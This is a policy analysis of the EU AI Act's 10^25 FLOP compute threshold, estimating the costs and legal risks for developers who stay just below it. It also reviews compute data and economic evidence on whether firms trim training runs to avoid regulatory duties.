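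Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects hundreds of models to exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years and doesn't see how the AI Office could supervise them, according to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, a report on the Taiwanese news site udn. The European Commission still describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". If 100 models exceeded the threshold, the AI Office's safety team would have fewer than 40 people to supervise them.

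Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would free every developer between the two figures from the presumption. A company that had cut its training run to 9 × 10^24 to avoid Article 55 would then have trained a weaker model unnecessarily. This possibility gives a developer near the threshold a reason to train the model it wants, contest the classification and wait. The reason is weaker for a company that has to sign a chip contract this winter, because the Commission has not announced a date for its decision.

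Slaughter and May also warns that the compute threshold could miss distilled models. The Commission could respond by adding benchmark scores to the test for systemic risk. A developer would then gain much less by staying under the compute threshold, because a smaller model with high scores would face the same duties.

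## What it costs to keep a model below a threshold

A developer that stays under 10^25 FLOP avoids EU duties that could cost between about $1.5 million and $7 million in the first year. If it had planned to use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and stops at 10^25, it also saves about $3.5 million in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's price. But its model is weaker, and it may spend money on other methods to recover some of the lost capability.

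### A smaller run, measured in waiting time

Better methods keep reducing the compute that a given performance requires. If that amount falls by a factor of g every year, a developer that cuts its run by a factor of r has to wait t years before the smaller run produces the model that the larger run would have produced today:

t = ln r / ln g

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, which makes g roughly 3. The estimate used more than 200 results on two text-prediction benchmarks between 2012 and 2023. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that g had risen to about 4. The table also includes a faster case, with g at 6.

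| Planned run compared with the run allowed | Wait at 3x a year | Wait at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 month | 3 weeks |
| 1.5 times | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 times | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the wait after a tenfold cut could be 1.4 to 3.9 years. They measured how well models predict text, and skill at programming or planning may improve at a different rate. Their data end before reasoning models appeared. A mid-sized developer can use only the improvements it discovers or others publish, so its g may be lower than the industry's.

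The safety margin adds to the wait. A developer that allows for a 30% error in its compute estimate would plan for 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which cuts a 1.5 × 10^25 run almost in half. At 3x a year, its wait grows from 4.4 months to a little over seven. It can avoid most of this added wait by tracking compute closely during training and stopping just below the threshold.

Keeping one model below a threshold causes a much shorter delay than keeping every model below it. If chips keep improving at the pace that Heim and Koessler cite, a firm with a flat budget can buy about 1.4 times as much compute each year. A firm that could afford 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP this year could afford 2.9 × 10^25 in two years. If it still stops at 10^25, its wait for algorithmic progress to make up the difference will have grown from 4.4 months to nearly a year, assuming algorithmic efficiency triples annually. A developer trying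 to keep pace with the largest runs, which were growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, would fall behind by a further 15 months for every year it stayed at the same compute.

One of the EU's counting rules shortens the wait a little for developers that do a lot of research. The European Commission doesn't count compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as compute used in exploratory projects that lead to a more efficient training technique. So a developer can run any number of these experiments without using up its allowance. It still has to pay for them, and a 40-person company already spending $7 million on experiments may not be able to afford many more.

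### Distillation

A developer can try to make up the loss by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an unusually clear test of this in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples and trained six smaller models on them. Four of the six came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had received very different amounts of pre-training.

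The compute figures below use the Commission's approximate formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, with the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5. A token is a word or part of a word. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Student's size | Estimated pre-training compute | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
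| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| 7 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 14 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

Newer models have long since passed these scores, but the pattern is a good test of Heim and Koessler's claim that cutting compute cuts capability. It did here, even though every student had the same teacher, but the size of the loss varied widely. Going from the largest student to the next one down removes more than half of the compute and lowers the score on each test by about three points. Going from 14 billion parameters to 1.5 billion removes about nine-tenths of the compute and lowers the mathematics score by 41 points and the science score by 25.

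A developer that cuts its run by a third is in a position more like the first of these. But the small loss at the top may partly reflect the teacher's limit, since the students were trained to imitate R1, which scored 79.8% and 71.5%. All four students are also well below 10^25 FLOP, and the curve could have a different shape at larger scales.

DeepSeek's results are weaker evidence that distillation can replace a large training run. R1 is based on V3, whose pre-training used around 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula, slightly less than the largest student's. Distillation gave the students the results of R1's reinforcement learning, but their developer had already pre-trained them in the usual way.

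DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter model, without a teacher. That model scored 47.0% in mathematics and 55.0% in science, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the distilled version. A developer without access to a stronger model would therefore have got the lower scores, at least with DeepSeek's methods.

Distillation takes very little compute once a teacher model is available. If each of the 800,000 examples is 10,000 tokens long, generating them takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the largest student on them once takes about 1.6 × 10^21. The EU counts the compute used for generation if the examples aren't public, but even then the total is about 0.02% of the 10^25 threshold. A developer that generated 100 examples for every one it kept would still use less than 1%.

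Chip rental for the smallest projects costs almost nothing. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 examples from one of Google's reasoning models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $12 at $1.80 per GPU-hour, and raised the model's score from 8 to 15 of the 30 AIME problems. Staff cost far more than chips. Three engineers working for three months would cost $225,000, at the $300,000 a year each assumed for the compliance estimates.

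The developer pays for distillation only once, but needs a teacher model that has already been trained. The big commercial services generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so the teacher generally has to be an open model with a permissive licence, such as R1, or a larger model that the developer trained itself.

Distilling from one's own larger model is legally less settled. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total. But in the same guidelines, it treats everything a provider does after a large pre-training run as development of a single model, and it cites distillation as one reason why it is hard to distinguish one model from another. It also considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. If a company keeps a 5 × 10^25 FLOP teacher in-house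 and sells only the student, the Commission could therefore argue that the EU duties cover the teacher as well. The company would then have avoided neither the large run nor the duties.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments, addressed this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

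### Post-training

Distillation brought the largest student close to R1, but R1's own skill came from reinforcement learning on V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 39.2% in mathematics and 59.1% in science, while R1 scored 79.8% and 71.5%. In September 2025, the company reported in Nature that the work took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, excluding failed attempts and staff. Pre-training V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, so R1's extra training used about 5% as much.

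That 5% is more than the 1% that Heim and Koessler described as usual, but less than the roughly 14% in the largest case they knew of. (They set aside a small robotics model that had used about 200%.) The share has grown since. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. A chart at a product launch is weak evidence for an exact figure, and laboratories rarely publish the split, so the share at other companies could be anywhere in between.

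This change matters for Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training. They gave three reasons for it:

- scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute
- post-training was too small to make much difference to the total
- regulators and firms would have to measure again each time somebody fine-tuned a model

The second reason no longer holds for models like Grok 4. The first reason has become a problem for thresholds, because two models with the same pre-training compute can now have very different amounts of total training.

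The EU counts both pre-training and reinforcement learning toward its 10^25 FLOP threshold. If it counted only pre-training, a developer could stop pre-training just short of the threshold and then do as much reinforcement learning as it wanted. Under the EU rule, a developer that splits its compute evenly between the two can use only 5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, half of what a pre-training-only rule would allow. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, it would take 7.6 months to make up the difference. A developer that spends only 5% of its compute on post-training would need about two weeks.

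Post-training helps a developer get under the EU's threshold only if the developer had divided its compute badly between pre-training and post-training. A company that had planned very little reinforcement learning could produce a better model with less total compute by moving some of its pre-training budget there. But it would have had good reason to do that even without a threshold.

The same objection applies to the 5- to 20-fold gain that Heim and Koessler cite for improvements after the main run. If the developer in the example would have made the same improvements to the larger model, it is still 4.4 months behind where it would have been, even though the gain equals 1.5 to 2.7 years of waiting at 3x a year.

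Training after release also counts toward the threshold. A developer that released its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then used 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month for further reinforcement learning would reach 10^25 after five months, unless it improved the model more slowly or started a new one.

### Inference scaling

Using more compute to run a model is the one method that adds nothing to the EU's count, unless the developer trains on the resulting answers. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) reviewed several ways to do this and concluded that a developer could often cut training compute about tenfold by using roughly ten to a hundred times more compute per answer.

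If that trade also holds for smaller cuts, a developer that cuts its training run by a factor of 1.5 needs between 1.5 and 2.25 times as much compute per answer to make up for it. For a developer that spends $4 million a year running its model, the extra compute would cost between $2 million and $5 million a year. The $3.5 million saved on training would cover this for about eight to 21 months, after which staying small would cost the developer money. The extra cost rises with the number of users, so it is higher for a successful model. A research group that uses its model only occasionally would hardly notice the extra cost.

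The method works best where the developer can easily check an answer, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests, because the model can make many attempts and keep one that works. A legal memo is harder to improve this way. Muennighoff's team measured the effect of longer reasoning by forcing their model to continue when it would have stopped. Its score on the AIME rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30, and further extensions eventually stopped helping.

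Ansari suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Under the tradeoff between training and inference compute that Villalobos and Atkinson describe, a hundredfold saving in training would require 100 to 10,000 times more compute per answer, which would be too expensive for nearly all commercial products.

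Long reasoning also makes users wait. A company selling a programming assistant may lose customers if its replies take twice as long as a competitor's, and that loss doesn't appear in the computing bill.

As with post-training, competitors can also scale inference. But a developer chooses how much inference to use each time a model runs, so it can pay for more than it would otherwise have thought worthwhile. Inference scaling is therefore better than the other methods at replacing a small amount of lost training compute, as long as the developer doesn't have many users.

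### Starting from another developer's model

A company can also skip pre-training and build on someone else's released model. Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to the Commission's FAQ, this happens only "in exceptional circumstances".

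The limit of one third of the original training compute is generous. If an open model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use up to 10^25 FLOP to adapt it, about $7 million of chip rental, without taking on the duties of a provider. That is many times what DeepSeek spent turning V3 into R1. The company would sell a product based on a model far above the threshold, while the original developer carried the systemic-risk duties for the model it released.

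For a firm planning a run just over 10^25, building on an existing open model may well be the cheapest alternative. It saves nearly all of the $7 million or more that pre-training would cost, and the firm loses no capability if a suitable open model is at least as good as the one it would have built. But the firm can't choose the original training data or fix faults that arose in pre-training, may have to accept licence conditions, and depends on the original developer for new versions. A company whose selling point is a European model trained from scratch would be giving up its business. Building on an open model also affects research direction more than trimming a run does, because the firm's researchers stop working on pre-training altogether.

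The rule has odd effects near the threshold. Suppose an open model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unconnected company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the company isn't a provider on the Commission's rough test because it added less than a third of the original compute. If it adds 3.5 × 10^24 instead, it becomes a provider. The Commission counts the compute behind any weights that a developer builds into its model, so the total of 1.25 × 10^25 would then seem to put the company in the systemic-risk class.

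The rule is stricter when a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it becomes a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs only about $23,000 to rent. A company that passes this lower limit owes documentation only for its own changes, which is a mild consequence. In most cases the stricter rule won't apply, because the company can estimate the original's compute from the model's size and the amount of training data.

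The allowance covers only independent companies. Work that a developer does on its own model, or has another firm do on its behalf, counts towards the original total. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own online service, the Commission thinks control of the parameters may be important in deciding which of them made the change.

These rules cover most of the known ways around a threshold. Ansari lists four that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a small trained model into a larger one, and using extra inference. The EU counts the compute behind reused or expanded weights towards the new model. It counts fine-tuning in full when the original provider does it and applies the one-third rule to anyone else. Inference is the only one of the four that it does not count.

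### When a small model works too well

Under *Article 51*, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class whatever its compute. A model trained with all the methods above and only 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore still be in the class if it were as good as the best models, although the notice requirement depends on compute for now.

The legal risk of staying below the threshold grows with the capability of the resulting model. The risk is slight for the developer that cuts its training run from 1.5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP, because its model would have been well behind the leading ones at either size. It would be far greater for a much stronger developer that trained a leading model with a small run.

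When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold, it considers the factors in Annex XIII of the Act, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. It presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That number doesn't depend on compute, and a popular programming tool could easily reach it. Reaching it doesn't automatically lead to designation, because it is only one factor.

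The European Commission's help desk for the Act adds that, for models used in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), the degree of autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive. This is awkward for a developer that relies on inference scaling, because many agents get their results through long chains of reasoning and repeated use of tools.

Designation is less threatening than a fine because it isn't retroactive. The systemic-risk duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and a developer that had counted its compute honestly and stayed below the threshold has done nothing wrong up to then. But it would have to build testing and security teams in a hurry, with a model already on sale, after paying to keep that model below the threshold. It could ask the Commission to reconsider only after six months and with new reasons.

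The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power on any model below 10^25 FLOP by late November 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a regulator focused on the largest companies, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. The same issue covers an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to be able to verify compute claims. A developer that finishes close to the threshold should therefore expect questions about its count and keep the records behind its estimate, as the guidelines already require.

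The July 2026 amendments don't seem to have changed the threshold either, judging by Legal 500's summary for businesses, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The threshold could move in either direction. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, but Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a training run of a given size produces a more capable model every year. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements among the developments the Commission has to respond to. Even a small reduction would cover a developer training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, though EU governments have been asking for a higher threshold.

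### The methods compared

The table applies to a developer that planned a training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but limits it to 10^25. The costs are illustrative and depend on the assumptions above. "Wait" means the time until better algorithms make up for the smaller run.

| Method | Capability lost | Added cost | Remaining legal risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller run only | A wait of 2.7 to 4.4 months, longer if the developer stays small for years | None; saves about $3.5 million in chip rental | Low: later training can push the total over 10^25 |
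| Smaller run with distillation | Less, if a stronger teacher is available and the developer wouldn't have used it anyway | About $225,000 once, mostly staff | Low with an outside teacher; unsettled if the teacher is the developer's own larger model |
| Smaller run with more post-training | Less, if the developer had planned too little; otherwise the same as a smaller run | Chips from $300,000, once, plus staff; uses up part of the 10^25 | Moderate: every later round of training counts |
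| Smaller run with more inference | Possibly none on tasks with checkable answers, some on others | $2 million to $5 million a year for a firm that spends $4 million on running its model | Low now; higher for capable agents, which the Commission may designate |
| Another developer's open model | None if the open model is good enough, but the firm loses control over pre-training | Adaptation only; saves most of the cost of pre-training | Low while the changes use less than a third of the original compute |

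## What firms have done when faced with thresholds

A developer that planned a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could stop at 10^25, fall a few months behind and escape the EU's heavier duties. There seems to be no public case of a developer doing this, but there is little evidence to go on because the EU's duties are little more than a year old, few developers train near the threshold, and most keep their compute figures secret. Economists have much better data on firms in other industries, some of which shrank or held back to avoid rules that mostly required disclosure.

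### Models above the thresholds

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Developers announced about two more such models a month during 2024. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in the database was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects these counts forward. The last two rows below are its median forecasts.

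| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2025 (forecast) | 45 | 7 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 77 | 24 |

The forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP. The 95th percentile for the first figure is 306.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives slightly higher numbers for the 10^26 threshold, with about 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch's researchers project the largest training run of each year from spending, chip prices and run length, then assume that other models will be spread out below it much as they have been since 2010.

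The forecast doesn't allow for any effect of regulation, so it could serve as a rough picture of a world without thresholds. If far fewer models appeared than it predicts, the law might be one reason. But its scenarios for the start of 2027 range from about 10 to about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP, so you couldn't tell from the total whether regulation had stopped five developers from crossing the threshold.

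Rising counts don't rule out avoidance either. The number of models above 10^25 could double in a year even if several developers had cut the compute they used for training to stay below it. Finding those developers requires looking at how models are distributed close to the threshold.

### How economists detect avoidance

Economists look for bunching, an unusual cluster of firms just below the size at which a rule starts to apply. They group firms into narrow size bands and fit a smooth curve through the bands far from the threshold. They use the curve to estimate how many firms each band near the threshold would contain without the rule.

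Suppose the curve implies 100 firms in every size band, but an economist finds 160 in the band just below the threshold and 70, 80 and 90 in the three bands above it. The 60 extra firms below match the 60 missing above, which suggests that 60 firms shrank or stopped growing to avoid the rule. Firms are missing from all three bands above the threshold, so some gave up as much as three bands' worth of size.

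The width of that gap also gives an estimate of the rule's cost. The firm that came down furthest must have found the rule about as costly as shrinking, since slightly larger firms chose to comply. In the notation used earlier for a developer that trims a run, if the largest planned run that a developer would cut is T*, then

C ≈ ½ × k × (T* − L)²

where C is the crossing cost, L is the threshold and k measures how quickly profit falls as a firm moves away from its best size. An economist can observe the gap but has to estimate k separately. If k is half as large as assumed, the same cluster implies half the cost. Heavy bunching can therefore mean that a rule is expensive or that firms can avoid it cheaply.

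The method requires many firms, accurate measurements, and no other influence on behavior at the same size. That last condition is hard to meet at 10^25 and 10^26 because both are round numbers, which people choose regardless of the law.

### Looking for a cluster near 10^25

By about June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it published compute estimates for 25 of them. Twelve developers account for the 33 models. The estimates are spread as follows:

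| Estimated training compute | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 |

Six of the nine models in the first row are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, where we would expect few models if developers were avoiding the threshold. If the 19 models in the first two rows were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only two or three would fall in that range. Inflection, an American startup, trained two of the six. The others came from Mistral in France, Zhipu and Huawei in China, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Developers like these could have stayed below the threshold with a small cut in compute.

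However, the six models are weak evidence that developers ignored the threshold. Inflection announced the first of its two models in November 2023, the month before EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP. The company said it had used 10^25 FLOP, which looks like a rounded figure. For its second model, Inflection reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute. That would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI's researchers raised the figure to 10^25 because they judged that a better model from the same company had probably used at least as much compute as the first.

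Other models fall a little below the threshold. Meta reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP for its video generator Movie Gen. Alibaba used about 7.9 × 10^24 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, and Meta used about 6.3 × 10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Meta probably wasn't trying to stay under the threshold, since it trained a larger version of Llama with 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI found 22 more models that it thinks are probably below 10^25, though it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

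Measurement error is the main obstacle to testing whether developers keep training runs just below a threshold. Epoch AI classed only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the rest, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute. If a developer had deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^24, an error of that size could put the estimate anywhere from 4.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. In the wider database, even records labelled "Confident" may be wrong by a factor of three. If developers were trimming 5% or 10% from their runs, the resulting cluster would not be visible in this data.

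There may also be too few models to test for an effect, even with perfect figures. If the law had led every developer planning a run of up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to reduce it, about two or three of the models released between March 2023 and June 2025 would have changed, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

Training compute is becoming harder for outsiders to calculate because developers are publishing less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their most compute-intensive models.

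The European Commission will have better information, because providers must report their compute when they expect to pass 10^25. But it would have to ask for figures from the developers of interest here, which stay below the threshold and so don't have to report. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23, above which the Commission treats most language models as general-purpose, would give researchers a much bigger sample. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above it by spring 2025. However, developers gain less from staying below 10^23, because the duties they would avoid are mostly documentation.

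### Too early for the strongest incentive

Developers had finished all but one of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list before the EU's duties began in August 2025, and models on the market by then have a grace period until August 2027. Meta was still training the exception, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch AI compiled the list. Developers training models in 2024 therefore had little immediate reason to avoid the threshold, although a far-sighted company might have wanted to establish itself as a developer of smaller models.

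Mistral had the strongest reason to plan for the threshold, since it is based in the EU and France had asked for a higher threshold on behalf of companies like it. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large, released in February 2024, and 2.1 × 10^25 to train its successor, released that July. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first is based on the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices. If they are roughly right, Mistral nearly doubled its training compute in the months after EU negotiators agreed on the threshold.

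Huawei published enough detail about its Pangu Ultra model in 2025 for Epoch AI to calculate that training used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Using about 10% less compute would have kept the model under the threshold in the EU AI Act, which was already law. But Huawei may never have planned to offer the model in Europe, in which case the threshold didn't matter to it.

There is even less evidence that developers trimmed training compute to stay below 10^26. Executive Order 14110 attached reporting duties to that threshold from October 2023 until January 2025. If developers had done so to avoid these duties, one would expect several models at around 9 × 10^25, but Epoch AI's list contains none between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26.

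The nearest model below the 10^26 FLOP threshold is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but the estimate that its training used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is doubtful. Epoch AI's researchers elsewhere suggest about $200 million as an illustrative cost for its pre-training. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, so $200 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26. Their price is optimistic, but even at twice that price GPT-4.5 would have been above the threshold.

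No developer seems to have said publicly that it sized a training run to stay below a threshold. This is weak evidence that none has, because a company that did so would have little reason to announce it. Customers might take the announcement as a sign that the model was weak, and regulators might look more closely at the company's other models. The company would more likely describe its model as efficient, as would a company that had never considered the law.

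Some of the best-known small models were small for reasons unrelated to the thresholds. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add measures of what models can do. American export controls had limited the chips DeepSeek could buy, which gave it a strong reason to use less compute regardless of EU rules. Its V3 model used about a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so if DeepSeek had only been trying to stay below the threshold, it could have used about three times as much.

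### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a few days after the EU's duties took effect. It was probably the first of OpenAI's numbered flagship models to use less training compute than its predecessor. The timing could suggest that the law had an effect.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) explains the drop by improvements in reinforcement learning, and regulation is not part of the explanation. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then made reinforcement learning much more productive, so a developer could gain at least as much from tripling its small post-training budget as from tripling its much larger pre-training budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training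 compute.

Using their illustrative prices, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. Any company would find that attractive. It is harder to explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get something better still.

Epoch AI thinks post-training a larger model would have taken OpenAI too long. Post-training a large model requires many experiments, each more expensive than on a small model, and training tasks that take time to design. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. According to Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the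 result.

Outsiders inferred this account from public information, since OpenAI hasn't published the compute of either model. OpenAI shifted from pre-training toward experiments, and the EU doesn't count most compute used for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run shrank. A company trying to stay under a threshold might make the same changes.

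The size of the cut is also inconclusive, because Epoch AI gives no total for GPT-5. A tenfold reduction from Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 would give 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold, while a threefold reduction would leave the model well above it.

But OpenAI had little to gain from getting GPT-5 under a threshold. It already had several models above 10^25, including GPT-4o, so it had to build the testing and reporting systems anyway. GPT-5 was also a leading model on release, so its capabilities would have triggered the heavier duties whatever its compute. No American threshold applied that summer, because the executive order was no longer in force and SB 53 had not yet been enacted.

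Timing alone can't separate these explanations, because reasoning methods matured, competition in coding intensified and the EU's duties began within a year. All the explanations fit a single before-and-after comparison of one company. Telling them apart requires comparing it with a company that faced the same law but made a different choice, or one that made the same choice without facing the law.

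xAI is an example of the first. It faced the same EU duties, yet its Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, is the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is fifty times the EU's threshold, and around half the 10^27 that Sacks attributes to leading models, though the largest runs may not be public.

The explanations also imply different amounts of compute for later models. If OpenAI cut compute because post-training temporarily gave better returns, it should increase compute again once it can scale post-training on larger models, as Epoch AI forecast for GPT-6. If the law caused the cut, OpenAI should keep its models small for as long as the duties last. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so a good estimate of that model's compute would be a better test than GPT-5's release date.

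### Who signed the EU's code

Developers have been more open about their view of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies had signed it by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed.

The European Commission says that companies that sign the code of practice will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in another way. Signatories can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The same article reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined a task force,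 led by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code (*AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, Bertuzzi, 2026, reported its first meeting). Signatories therefore have some influence over how heavy the duties become.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, and he predicted that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe. Meta must still meet the Act's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and it had already trained Llama 3.1 well above that threshold.

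xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. This is the expensive chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models. The company said that the other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation, and it singled out the copyright rules as going too far. Those rules apply to general-purpose models on either side of 10^25. xAI therefore objected most to the duties it could not have escaped by training a smaller model.

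The same article names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as major Chinese companies that hadn't signed. None of them had a model on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025, so the safety chapter may have been irrelevant to them. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Aleph Alpha weren't on the list either, but they signed.

A signature is therefore a poor guide to a developer's compute plans. Large companies may have signed because they expected to be covered anyway and preferred the smaller fines. When Google signed, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said he was still worried about slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. The signatures suggest that the largest developers thought the duties were manageable, but they don't show how the duties would affect a forty-person firm deciding whether to train its first large model.

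Meta has also responded to European rules by changing where it released a model while keeping its research plans. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU because it considered regulation there unpredictable. The main dispute at the time was over the use of personal data for training and had little to do with compute thresholds.

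### Disclosure rules for American listed companies

American securities law provides the closest parallel to a compute threshold with disclosure duties. Publicly traded companies must publish financial reports, and the requirements become stricter as a company's public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, increases. Companies above the best-known threshold, $75 million, had to file their reports sooner, and from 2004 they also had to pay an auditor to examine their internal financial controls.

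Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu studied several such thresholds in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), covering rules that came into force between 1992 and 2012. They found significant bunching in companies' public float below several thresholds, and used it to estimate what companies would pay to avoid the rules, in the way described above.

The total cost of disclosure and internal governance rules has been estimated at 4.1% of the market value of the median listed company, which would be about $20 million for a company worth $500 million. Market value reflects profits in all future years, so this figure isn't comparable with one year's compliance bill. It also covers all the rules together, while a compute threshold would correspond to only one of them.

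The study is evidence against the idea that paperwork is always too small a burden to change what firms do. This may be partly because an estimate based on behaviour includes everything that companies dislike about a rule. Managers may fear what competitors learn from the reports, or resent the time they spend with auditors. Counts of staff hours, like the Commerce Department's 5,000 hours, leave out these concerns.

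Public float is also fairly easy to adjust. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman examined companies with a reason to keep their float under $75 million. These companies paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and announced more bad news. Customers would not have noticed these steps, but the companies also invested less than comparable firms, which changed the business itself.

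Ewens and his co-authors found that the rules explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed American companies. So firms can respond clearly to a threshold while the industry changes mostly for other reasons. Similarly, a few AI developers might trim their training runs while competition and new methods do far more to determine what most researchers work on.

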